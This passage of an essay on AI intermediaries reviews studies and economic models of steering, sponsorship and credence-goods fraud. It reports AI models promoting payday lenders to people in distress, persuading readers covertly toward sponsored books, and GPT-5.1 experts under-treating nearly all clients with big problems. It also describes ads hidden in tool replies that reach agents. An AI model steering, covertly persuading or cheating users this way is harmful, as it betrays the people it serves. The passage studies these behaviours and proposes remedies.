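| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
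| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may not be the main reason the winning request worked, despite the paper's title. That request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and this rule worked nearly as well by itself. It gives the right answer here because the flights are so similar. Picking the cheapest option would be a poor way to choose a hotel, and a table won't help either if the assistant fills it with hotels that pay commission.

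In both studies another AI model, the judge, classified the replies, so the exact percentages also depend on which model was used. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the sponsor's share was 47%, 65% or 71%. The judges disagreed even more about whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, so the last column of the earlier table is especially uncertain. An early version of the replication put the sponsor's share at only 4.7%, because the judge used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict. With the table request, however, all three judges put the rate below 2%, so the improvement is much more certain than the starting level.

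### When the rent is due

Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors that no assistant should recommend: two payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. In the system prompt, they asked the model to promote the lenders "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The user wrote that the rent was due in a few days and they were a few hundred dollars short, or that they couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, and asked what to do.

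Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the lenders. The other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time, although Wu and colleagues note that models recognise both companies as predatory. This makes it harder to argue that the models were just following instructions, because the instruction asked them to consider the client's benefit, and they could have obeyed it without mentioning either lender.

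In the replication, the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted these replies by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count warnings against such loans. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, because the error rate could be about 10% even if all 30 were counted correctly, but no plausible correction would change the overall result.

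Maier and colleagues tried their added requests only on the flights, and they doubt that comparison would help here. Someone who needs money by Friday can't shop around. The best option may also be something nobody pays to promote, such as asking the landlord for another week, so a table of loans could omit it. The researchers conclude that only the model's safety training can protect this person. An operator could also refuse such lenders' money, which wouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

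### Choosing a book

Asking for a table helps only clients who think to ask for one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant steers them. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and let each choose an e-book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, priced at $7.40 on average. A fifth of the books each person saw were secretly sponsored. The researchers picked these at random, so on average they were as good as the rest.

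One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to one of five AI models, which showed them five books at a time with the sponsored one first. In the first of these groups, the model described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. In the third, it had the same instructions, but the researchers warned people about the promotion and added "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, it had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

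| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat did not significantly change how often people chose a sponsored book, but telling the model to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points. This means about one person in three chose a sponsored book because of what the model wrote. The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were about equally persuasive.

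The models praised nearly every sponsored book and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. They were also much more likely to connect it to the reader's own tastes. But readers most often chose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Because the models chose these tactics themselves, the readers who prompted such replies may simply have been easier to persuade. Plainly false claims were rare, so a court that looked for a false statement, as in the case of the specialist David Finnerty, would usually find none.

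Only 22% of the people whom the model openly tried to persuade reported any bias, and this share fell to 15% when the model hid its aim. Hiding its aim made the model less persuasive because it had to treat the books more evenly, but it still sold far more sponsored books than neutral descriptions did. An operator that fears being caught can therefore accept fewer sales so that fewer clients notice the bias.

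### Did the persuasion hurt anyone?

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, since those who had been talked into a book valued it as much as those who had chosen freely.

The test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Each group had about 400 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points. In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, which suggests that few cared much about their choice. The sponsored books were also chosen at random and free to the reader, whereas a real sponsor may pay for recommendations because its product is expensive or hard to sell. The experiment shows that a model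 can redirect people's choices, but the flight test gives a better idea of what that could cost them.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, but by only one point in the search group. This modestly supports the idea that clients punish an intermediary that steers them. However, people had to be told about the sponsorship by the researchers, and most of those who had first chosen to keep their book still kept it.

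### Why the labels failed

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Given the size of the groups, this difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from zero to a reduction of about twelve points. Even a twelve-point reduction would have left nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers also ran the two groups two weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison.

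Most people in this study followed the advice despite having a warning and a label on every promoted book. Theoretical work had suggested that disclosure would help naive clients by making them wary. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the model's arguments. The labels didn't change those arguments, and models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

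On a search page, a shopper who distrusts a sponsored result can look at the next one. In a chat, the same model that promotes the sponsored product also describes the alternatives in discouraging terms, and no label marks those descriptions as part of the advertisement. A more effective label would have to cover the whole conversation. Instead of labels, Salvi and colleagues favor separating recommendations from commercial aims, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques an assistant may use. If OpenAI honors its promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, that would be one way of separating recommendations from commercial aims.

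### What outsiders can learn about real assistants

Real assistants give strong recommendations. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries. This may make ChatGPT's advice feel more like a friend's, but the study doesn't show that anyone paid for the recommendations.

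The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, which makes steering harder to detect. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a hotel chain 20% of the time and a commission raises that to 25%. To detect the change reliably, an auditor would need about 1,100 requests with the commission and another 1,100 without it. An outside auditor could collect only the first set because they can't turn the commission off.

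Other researchers studied ChatGPT's ads using 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads appeared below the answers and separate from them, as OpenAI says they do. None of this research shows how often deployed assistants let payments affect what they recommend.

### An audit with simulated travellers

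A company can test its own assistant more directly, because it controls the instructions. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes an audit for travel websites and tries it out on AI models. No real person takes part, and other AI models play the travellers. The audit has five steps:

1. An AI sales agent, told to maximise the website's commission, recommends a package of flights and a hotel to a traveller and writes a message about it.
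2. The auditor prepares a second message about the same package, which gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras.
3. The simulated traveller reads each message separately. It rates how well the package fits, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels.
4. A fixed formula turns each set of ratings into a yes or a no.
5. The auditor subtracts the acceptance rate for the plain message from the rate for the sales message.

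Write *u* for what the package is worth to the traveller, *p* for its price and *b* for the traveller's budget. The traveller accepts if

*u* − *p* + *b* × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ *τb*,

where *τ* is the smallest gain the traveller will accept, as a share of the budget. The message can add or subtract at most 5% of the budget. Suppose the budget is $2,000, the package is worth $1,950 and costs $1,900, and the traveller wants a gain of at least $80. The actual gain is $50, so the traveller declines. If the sales message raises the fit rating from 0 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, it adds $36, and the traveller accepts.

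Liu tested 143 pairs of messages, each made up of a sales message and a plain one. When a Qwen model played the traveller, it accepted 12 packages only after the sales message and one only after the plain message, a difference of 11 out of 143, or 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but in a larger run with 270 pairs there was a significant difference of about 3 points.

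Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading, because the audit includes only travellers who were already close to saying yes or no. The messages also differ in more than motive. One is a sales pitch and the other is a bare list that discloses the commission, so a warm message from an honest agent might also have raised acceptance. Messages from the agent in Liu's simulation that was told to maximise the traveller's welfare would have made a fairer comparison, but the audit didn't use them. Because both messages describe the same package, the audit also can't detect an agent that picks the wrong hotel, which is the kind of steering the flight test found.

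A booking website could fix most of this by running the audit on real customers. It would tell the assistant about commissions in a random half of conversations, then compare what the two groups of customers bought, what they paid and how often they complained.

### Leaving out a question

An assistant can also steer by choosing what to ask. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of two pairs of headphones with scores out of ten:

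| | Price | First feature | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose a shopper is choosing between products A and B, and B's maker has paid for recommendations. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully answers comfort, so the assistant recommends B. But the shopper may care most about a feature the assistant never asked about, and A is much better on that feature.

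Li tested this on 40 invented cases. One AI model wrote the question, and a separate process that didn't know which product was sponsored chose the product. With a neutral question, it picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the question-writer that the platform would benefit from selling that product, but that it should stay helpful, changed nothing. The rate rose to 70% when the question-writer was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. These questions left the shopper worse off than the neutral ones in 12 of the 24 cases where the sponsored product wasn't the best choice.

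The cases were all variations on one simple pattern, and the shoppers were computer programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about real shopping. But the result exposes a gap in the information barriers that keep a broker's traders from seeing clients' orders. An AI company could withhold all information about sponsors from the model that makes the recommendation and still steer clients through the model that asks the questions. An AI judge that read 20 of these conversations found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the problem only when it also checked whether the question had covered the main difference between the products, which an auditor should check too.

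The mild instruction, which told the model only that the platform would profit, had no effect here. In many of Wu's flight trials, mentioning a commercial interest was enough to produce steering, but that prompt also asked the model to favour sponsors. Neither study shows that models steer clients without being told to. A company could still train an assistant to produce more sales, and the assistant might learn to steer without any written instruction for an auditor to find.

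### Ads that only the agent sees

An assistant may pass on advertising that its operator didn't sell. AI agents use outside tools, such as a shop's product search, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's reply goes to the model, and the client sees only what the model repeats. If the reply contains an ad, the client may never see the ad's label.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for ads aimed at AI agents in November 2026. Of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, 579 (0.57%) showed signs of advertising, and 226 returned ads when the researchers sent them requests. The true number may be higher, because many servers require a login. The researchers found 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but the operators of about half of the 226 servers had inserted the ads themselves, mostly as links that earned them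 a commission.

Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit "Sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links hid where they led. The ads often changed when the request showed an intention to buy, while the labelling stayed the same. The study tracks the ads only as far as the tool's reply, so it doesn't show how often they influenced an agent's choice or reached a person.

Labels may affect agents more than people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments, including those in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to choose a product. The effect was weaker when the system prompt told the agent that it worked for a booking platform. An agent's bias against the tag protects its client only from labeled ads, and it gives whoever runs the tool a reason to omit the label.

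Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding standard fields to every tool's reply to show whether an item is paid for, who paid, why the agent received it and where the link leads. The client's app could then display this information regardless of what the model wrote. A dishonest server could leave the fields blank, but many of its links would still contain the code that earns its commission, and an auditor could search for that code.

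## Fees and liability that make honest advice pay

Even when an intermediary is paid only by its client, the fee can give it a reason to advise that client badly. An estate agent earns a percentage of the sale price, so a higher price benefits both the agent and the owner, but the agent keeps very little of each extra dollar.

Suppose the commission on a house sale is 6%, and the seller's agent keeps 1.5% after the buyer's agent and both agents' firms have taken their shares. An offer of $300,000 arrives in the first week. The owner could probably get $310,000 by waiting ten more days, and would be $9,400 better off after commission. The agent would earn only $150 more and would have to arrange more viewings. So the agent has good reason to recommend the first offer, and the owner can't tell whether the advice reflects the market or the commission.

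Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves. An agent who owns the house keeps nearly all of any increase in the price and so has good reason to wait for a better offer. After adjusting for the houses' recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which an agent working for a client would have kept about $167.

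Holding out for a better offer would explain both the higher prices of agents' own houses and the longer time they took to sell. Agents may also own nicer houses in ways the records don't show, but that alone wouldn't explain the slower sales.

A steeper fee would give the agent more reason to wait. If the agent earned nothing on the first $290,000 and 15% of everything above it, the extra $10,000 would bring $1,500 instead of $150. But someone has to set the threshold, and the agent knows much better than the owner what the house should sell for. Fees for an AI agent that buys things are also hard to design. A percentage of the purchase price rewards it for overpaying, and a percentage of the discount rewards it for choosing shops that inflate their list prices.

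### Services the client can't judge

People who sell a house find out what it sold for, but many clients never learn whether they got what they needed. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge whether it was necessary or done well, even after receiving it. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed oil, the car runs as well as it would have with the oil, so the owner cannot tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

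Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which an expert can exploit such a client:

- under-treatment, when the client needs the expensive treatment and gets a cheap one that doesn't work;
- over-treatment, when the client needs the cheap treatment and gets the expensive one;
- overcharging, when the client gets the cheap treatment and pays for the expensive one.

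Only under-treatment is obvious to the customer, because the car still won't start. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. The part proves that he replaced something, which rules out overcharging, and a customer who knows about cars may also see whether it needed replacing. Knowledge does seem to protect people. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

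An AI agent that finds insurance could search briefly and recommend a policy that doesn't cover what the client needs, sell cover the client will never use, or charge for comparing forty insurers after looking at five.

### One market under three rules

Economists often study these frauds in a small imaginary market with four experts and four clients. Each client's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 to the client. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Experts know which problem a client has. They post a whole-number price for each treatment, and each client then chooses an expert or stays away and keeps 1.6. A client who visits an expert must pay even if the treatment fails.

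The right treatment creates a gain of 8 when the problem is small and 4 when it is big, or 6 on average. The rules determine how much of this gain the market delivers. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, work out what should happen under three sets of rules if everyone cares only about their own money.

With no rules, an expert earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Clients expect this. The treatment will work half the time, so a visit at price *p* is worth

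0.5 × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*.

That is better than staying away only if the price is 3 or less. At 3 the expert makes a profit of 1, and at 2 it makes nothing, so competition stops at 3. Clients earn 2 on average, and half the possible gain is lost.

Suppose next that clients can verify which treatment they received, so an expert can charge only for what it did. The expert will now prefer the treatment with the larger markup, which is the price minus the cost. If that is the cheap treatment, the best a competing expert can offer is to give it to everyone for 3, which leaves clients with 2. If it is the expensive treatment, the best offer is to give it to everyone for 7, which leaves clients with 3. But an expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes 1 either way, so it has no reason to lie. Its clients always get the right treatment, pay 5 on average and are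 left with 5, so they choose this expert.

Under liability, an expert has to solve the problem but can charge either price. It uses the cheap treatment when that is enough but always charges the higher price. Its average cost is 4, so competition brings that price down to 5, and clients earn 5. Clients with small problems subsidize those with big ones, but no treatment is wasted.

| Rule | Price | Client earns | Expert earns per client | Total |
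|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

### Equal markups

Clients who know an expert's costs can work out its incentives from its prices. An expert that charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so it will tell every client that the problem is small. If it charges 3 and 8 instead, it makes more on the expensive treatment and will tell every client that the problem is big. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that even a monopolist would choose equal markups. In this market it could charge 6 and 10 and make 4 on every client. It would make only 1 if its prices favoured the cheap treatment, because clients would pay no more than 3, and 2 if they favoured the expensive one, for which clients would pay up to 8.

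The proof assumes that clients know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "a very strong assumption". It also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth.

An AI intermediary that earns $10 on every hotel booking has equal markups if all hotels cost it the same to book. A 10% commission would make its markups unequal, since it would earn $10 on a $100 room and $30 on a $300 room. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give travel agents and insurance brokers as examples of experts who earn similar margins across products, often through a fixed fee.

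Two services with equal markups have different prices if their costs differ. In the imaginary market, the expensive treatment costs 4 more to provide, so its price has to be 4 higher. Suppose a quick answer costs an AI company 10 cents of computing and a thorough search costs $2.10. If a subscription covers both, the company is $2 better off each time it gives the quick answer instead. It could remove this bias by charging for computing at cost and adding the same fee to every task. But clients would then need proof of how much computing it had used, because otherwise it could bill them for the thorough search and run the quick one.

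### What 936 students did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play this market for money. The students played in groups of four experts and four clients for 16 rounds. The researchers varied whether experts were liable, whether clients could verify the treatment, whether clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and whether they could choose among experts. That made 16 versions of the market. These are the results when clients could choose among experts but not recognise them:

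| Rule | Clients who traded | Big problems under-treated | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiable treatment | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Liability | 99% | Impossible | 92% |
| Both | 98% | Impossible | 88% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts. In theory, verifiable treatment should have worked equally well, but it helped little, and not at all when each client faced a single expert. In that version, the market achieved 16% of the possible gain with verifiable treatment and 18% with no rules.

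The experts' prices explain much of the failure. In the single-expert version, only about 4% of price lists had equal markups, and about 95% had a higher markup on the cheap treatment. The most popular prices, 6 and 8, paid the expert twice as much for saying that the problem was small. They look fair because an honest expert and its client would each earn 4 from a small problem and 2 from a big one.

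When experts did post equal markups, they gave 40% of clients with small problems the expensive treatment, compared with 5% across all price lists. If the prices are 4 and 8 and the problem is small, the expert makes 2 with either treatment, while the client earns 6 with the cheap one and 2 with the expensive one. An expert who resents earning less than the client can therefore equalize their earnings at no cost by choosing the expensive treatment. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2015), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, use such feelings to explain why equal markups fail with human sellers.

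An expert who earns the same from honest and dishonest advice has no financial motive to give either, so a slight preference of any other kind can decide what the expert does. An AI intermediary could get such a preference from its training or from a line in its instructions.

Prices don't have to be balanced as precisely when both rules apply. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a liable expert stays honest even if it makes less on the expensive treatment, because it can't withhold that treatment from someone who needs it. For example, at prices of 4 and 6, it makes 2 on small problems and nothing on big ones, so over-treating a small problem would reduce its profit.

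### The same market with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub filled the market with copies of GPT-5.1, which played both experts and clients. Some experts had no stated objective, and others were told to maximise only their own earnings. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and objective, and for most combinations they also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds.

In the single-round markets, no client visited either kind of expert when there were no rules, but every client did under liability, which guaranteed good treatment. Both kinds of expert charged 8, so they made 4 per client and each client gained only 2, instead of the 5 that competition should have given them. Erlei and Meub didn't test liability over 16 rounds, where competition might have lowered the price, as it did under the other rules.

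The AI clients paid attention to how high the prices were and ignored the incentives that the markups created. With verifiable treatment, experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average. Those prices made the cheap treatment more profitable for the expert, so a client could expect to earn only 1, less than by staying away, yet all the clients came. The self-interested experts charged 5 and 9, and no clients came, although an honest expert at those prices would have left them with 3. Because the markups were equal, these experts had nothing to gain from lying. The clients may still have been right to doubt their honesty, but they trusted the other experts, whose prices gave them a clear reason to lie.

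Over 16 rounds prices fell, and most clients began to trade. The experts did not become more honest. This table sets their results beside those of the students, again without the chance to recognise experts:

| Experts | Big problems under-treated, no rules | Big problems under-treated, verifiable treatment | Average price paid, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% | 5.35 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 100% | 4.66 |
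| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings | 100% | 97% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 0% | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% | 3.43 |

When GPT-5.1 wasn't instructed to consider the client, it cheated nearly everyone who had a big problem. But the prompt told it to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged it to treat the market as a game to win. An assistant that advises a real person might behave better.

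The AI clients also tended to choose the same expert. Experts who had any clients served about three at a time, compared with one and a half among the students. When every client runs on the same model and looks for the lowest price, one cheap, dishonest expert can take most of the market.

### Recognising an expert

In another version of the 16-round market, the AI clients could tell the experts apart and remember how each had treated them. This did little to reduce under-treatment. With no rules, experts without a stated objective under-treated 87% of big problems rather than nearly all, and the self-interested ones still under-treated every one. Among the students, the same change lowered under-treatment from 73% to 64% with no rules, and from 53% to 36% with verifiable treatment.

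Erlei and Meub also report that recognition made some clients poorer, but the difference probably came from how many clients had small problems. With self-interested experts and no rules, clients earned 0.87 a round when they could recognise experts and 2.50 when they couldn't. In both versions the experts gave everyone with a big problem the cheap treatment, for about 4, so a client's earnings depended mainly on whether the problem happened to be small. The published averages imply that 48% of the clients who traded had small problems in the version with recognition and 69% in the one without. A similar imbalance affects other earnings comparisons in the study, including some between the market with no rules and the one with verifiable treatment. The fraud rates are better evidence because they count only clients who had the problem in question.

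### Telling the expert to care

A one-sentence instruction reduced under-treatment far more than verifiable treatment or recognition did. The last two rows of the table come from experts whose prompts told them to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or to "maximize the total payoff" of both. Likewise, in the flight-booking tests, models responded more to the operator's request than to the size of its commission.

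But the wording of the instruction matters. The experts that cared about fairness gave needlessly expensive treatment to 26% of clients with small problems, and to 39% when the treatment was verifiable. Over-treatment narrows the gap between what the client and the expert earn, so it can count as fair even though it wastes money. With no rules, the experts that maximised joint earnings set prices so low that they lost an average of 0.82 a round. A lower price doesn't change the joint total, so they could follow the instruction without covering their costs.

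A company would soon drop an instruction that loses it money. When treatment was verifiable, though, the fair experts made 0.85 a round, more than the self-interested ones (0.54) or those with no stated objective (0.69). Clients would pay the fair experts about twice as much. This is a hopeful sign that honesty can be profitable, but all the experts in each market had the same objective, so honest experts never had to compete with dishonest ones that charged less.

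### Publishing the objective

Different kinds of expert competed in an earlier experiment with real people. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), people playing experts either set prices and treated clients themselves or delegated both tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, the model always maximised the expert's earnings. In another, experts who delegated could choose its objective from four options, including fairness and joint earnings. Most experts delegated, and more did so when they could choose the objective. They chose self-interest and joint earnings most often.

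Another 610 people then played the clients. All of them saw each expert's prices and whether the expert had delegated, but only some saw the model's objective. With no rules, average earnings were:

| Model's objective | Could clients see it? | Client earned | Expert earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's earnings | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
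| Always the expert's earnings | No | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When clients couldn't see the objective of an expert's model, 53% of them went to an expert with a self-interested model and 20% to one whose model maximised joint earnings. The self-interested model charged 3 and 5, rather than 4 and 8, so clients chose the cheaper expert, which then cheated them. When clients could see the objective, 11% chose an expert with a self-interested model and 58% chose one whose model maximised joint earnings. Market entry was also higher, at 80% rather than 66%.

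Publication therefore made honesty profitable. It also helped honest models compete with human experts, who had no way to show their intentions. But companies might not publish voluntarily, because experts earned the most when every model was selfish and no client knew it (last row of the table).

Disclosed objectives were easier to trust in the experiment than they would be in practice. Clients could rely on the researchers to report the objective truthfully, but a company could publish one instruction and run another, or train the model to behave differently from what the instruction suggests. Erlei notes that regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures more than "cheap talk". The experts also didn't know that clients might see the objective. If they had, some of the selfish ones would probably have chosen a kinder-looking objective and looked for ways around it.

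A published objective may also protect clients less than they think. In Erlei's simulations under liability, the model instructed to maximise joint earnings overcharged clients 92% of the time. Overcharging moves money from the client to the expert without changing the total, so the model was still following its instruction. Clients would want the objective to cover the price as well as the treatment.

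### Effort that nobody sees

Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that experts in all these markets diagnose the problem perfectly and for free. They deliberately leave out the effort diagnosis takes, which a flat fee does not reward.

Suppose an AI agent's company earns a flat $10 for finding a flight, and another round of searching would cost it $1 and save the client $20 on average. The company makes $1 more if the agent skips that round and recommends the best flight it has found so far, which would be honest but poor advice.

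Paying the agent 10% of what it saves would make the extra search worthwhile, since the company would earn $2 for $1 of computing. But this brings back the problem of the estate agent's threshold, because someone has to decide what the client would otherwise have paid.

Random checks could work without such a figure. An auditor could take one task in 50, immediately repeat the search with much more computing power, and fine the company $100 if the agent had missed a clearly better option that an ordinary search would have found. If skipping the extra search always led to such a miss, each skipped search would cost the company an average of $2 in fines and save it $1. If it led to a miss only a third of the time, the average fine would be about 67 cents, less than the $1 saved, and the auditor would have to check more often or raise the fine.

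### Proof and money

Liability did best in both the student and the AI markets, and it can also make up for a lack of trust. In another of Erlei's experiments, when there were no rules, 66% of people visited an expert if the experts were human, compared with 44% to 50% if they were AI models. Under liability, 77% or 78% visited an expert, whether the experts were human or AI.

But in these experiments, liability made it impossible for an expert to under-treat. Real liability is only a threat to make the expert pay afterwards, and its strength depends on whether the client can prove what happened. Erlei and Meub acknowledge that proving fraud or negligence is often impossible.

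In the imaginary market, an expert saves 4 by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem. Let *q* be the chance that the client can prove it, *D* the damages a court would award and *W* the most that the expert can pay. The threat works only if

*q* × (the smaller of *D* and *W*) > 4.

If damages equal the 10 that the client lost, they deter fraud only if the client can prove more than 40% of such cases. If the expert can pay only 5, the threshold rises to 80%. An expert that can pay less than 4 is not deterred even if the client can always prove the fraud. Higher damages can make up for weak proof, but only if the expert can pay them. If clients can prove one case in ten, damages have to exceed 40.

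A full log of what the agent saw and did would raise *q*. But the company has little reason to keep a log that clients can use against it, so a rule might treat the company as at fault when the log is missing.

Records won't help if agents are liable only when the product fails. In the flight-booking test, the sponsor's ticket to Mumbai cost about twice as much as the alternative, but a customer who bought it would still have reached Mumbai. Most steering is like this. The hotel room is comfortable and the insurance pays out, but the client has paid too much. In the imaginary market, competition limits overcharging because clients see every expert's prices before they choose. A client who relies on an agent to find the prices lacks that protection. To cover such losses, liability would have to apply to the search and the recommendation as well as to the product.

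The agent has no money, so *W* has to come from a company. A large technology firm can pay for almost any mistake its agent makes with one client's shopping, but a small developer may have thousands of clients and little money. If a fault in its agent harms all of them at once, most will get nothing. A law could require such developers to carry insurance or leave a deposit with a third party. Insurance pays the clients but weakens the developer's reason to be careful, unless the insurer raises the premium after each claim. The insurer would also want to inspect the agent before covering it, because a fault shared by every copy could produce thousands of claims before the first premium increase.

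## When competition and reputation keep intermediaries honest

A client who can't prove that an intermediary cheated her can still take her business elsewhere. This can keep the intermediary honest only if a rival would treat her better and the intermediary would lose something when she left.

### What a lone broker costs

Suppose only one broker can bring buyers and sellers of used cameras together. Each buyer values a camera at between $0 and $100, and each seller has a lowest acceptable price in the same range. Every amount is equally likely, and the broker knows neither figure. In half of all pairs, the buyer values the camera at more than the seller's lowest price, so those pairs should trade.

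*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows which trades a broker would arrange if it cared only about its own profit. In this example, it would arrange a trade only when the gain is at least $50, which is true of one pair in eight.

The broker turns good trades away for the same reason any monopolist does. To win a buyer who values the camera at $70, it has to lower its price for the 30% of buyers who would have paid more, so the extra buyer brings in only $70 − $30 = $40. In general, a buyer with value *v* is worth *v* − (100 − *v*) = 2*v* − 100 to the broker. By the same reasoning, a seller whose limit is *c* costs it 2*c*. A trade is profitable if 2*v* − 100 is at least 2*c*, or equivalently if *v* − *c* is at least 50.

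The broker could set its prices by asking the buyer for the most she would pay and the seller for the least he would accept. It charges the buyer $25 plus half her stated maximum, and pays the seller $25 plus half his stated minimum. If her maximum is $90 and his minimum is $30, she pays $70, he receives $40, and the broker keeps $30. A buyer who understates her maximum pays less when she trades but loses some trades, and at these prices she does best by telling the truth.

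| Rule | Smallest gain that leads to a trade | Pairs that trade | Buyer's and seller's average gain per pair | Broker's average profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | Any | 50% | $16.67 | – |
| Best possible bargaining without a broker | $25 | 28% | $14.06 | – |
| Profit-maximising broker | $50 | 12.5% | $4.17 | $4.17 |

Nobody can reach the first row without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that when each side knows only its own price limit, no voluntary way of bargaining achieves every worthwhile trade, because people hold out for better prices. Here the subsidy would have to be at least $16.67 per pair, as much as all the trades are worth. To reach the second row, both sides only need to name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. So the broker doesn't cause every missed trade, but buyers and sellers would be more than three times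 as well off without it.

*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) gives regulation, privacy and lack of time as reasons why people can't always avoid intermediaries and deal directly, for example in property and some financial markets.

A broker that knew both limits, like the lamp dealer in the earlier example, would arrange every worthwhile trade and keep almost all of the gain. An AI intermediary that learns more about its clients may therefore complete more deals while leaving them no better off. A second broker should solve both problems, because it could win all the business by accepting a slightly smaller cut. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, two rival market makers are enough to reduce profits to zero.

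### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s, several dealers competed in every share on the American market Nasdaq, and prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded shares and found that in 70 of them, including Apple's, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares therefore cost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

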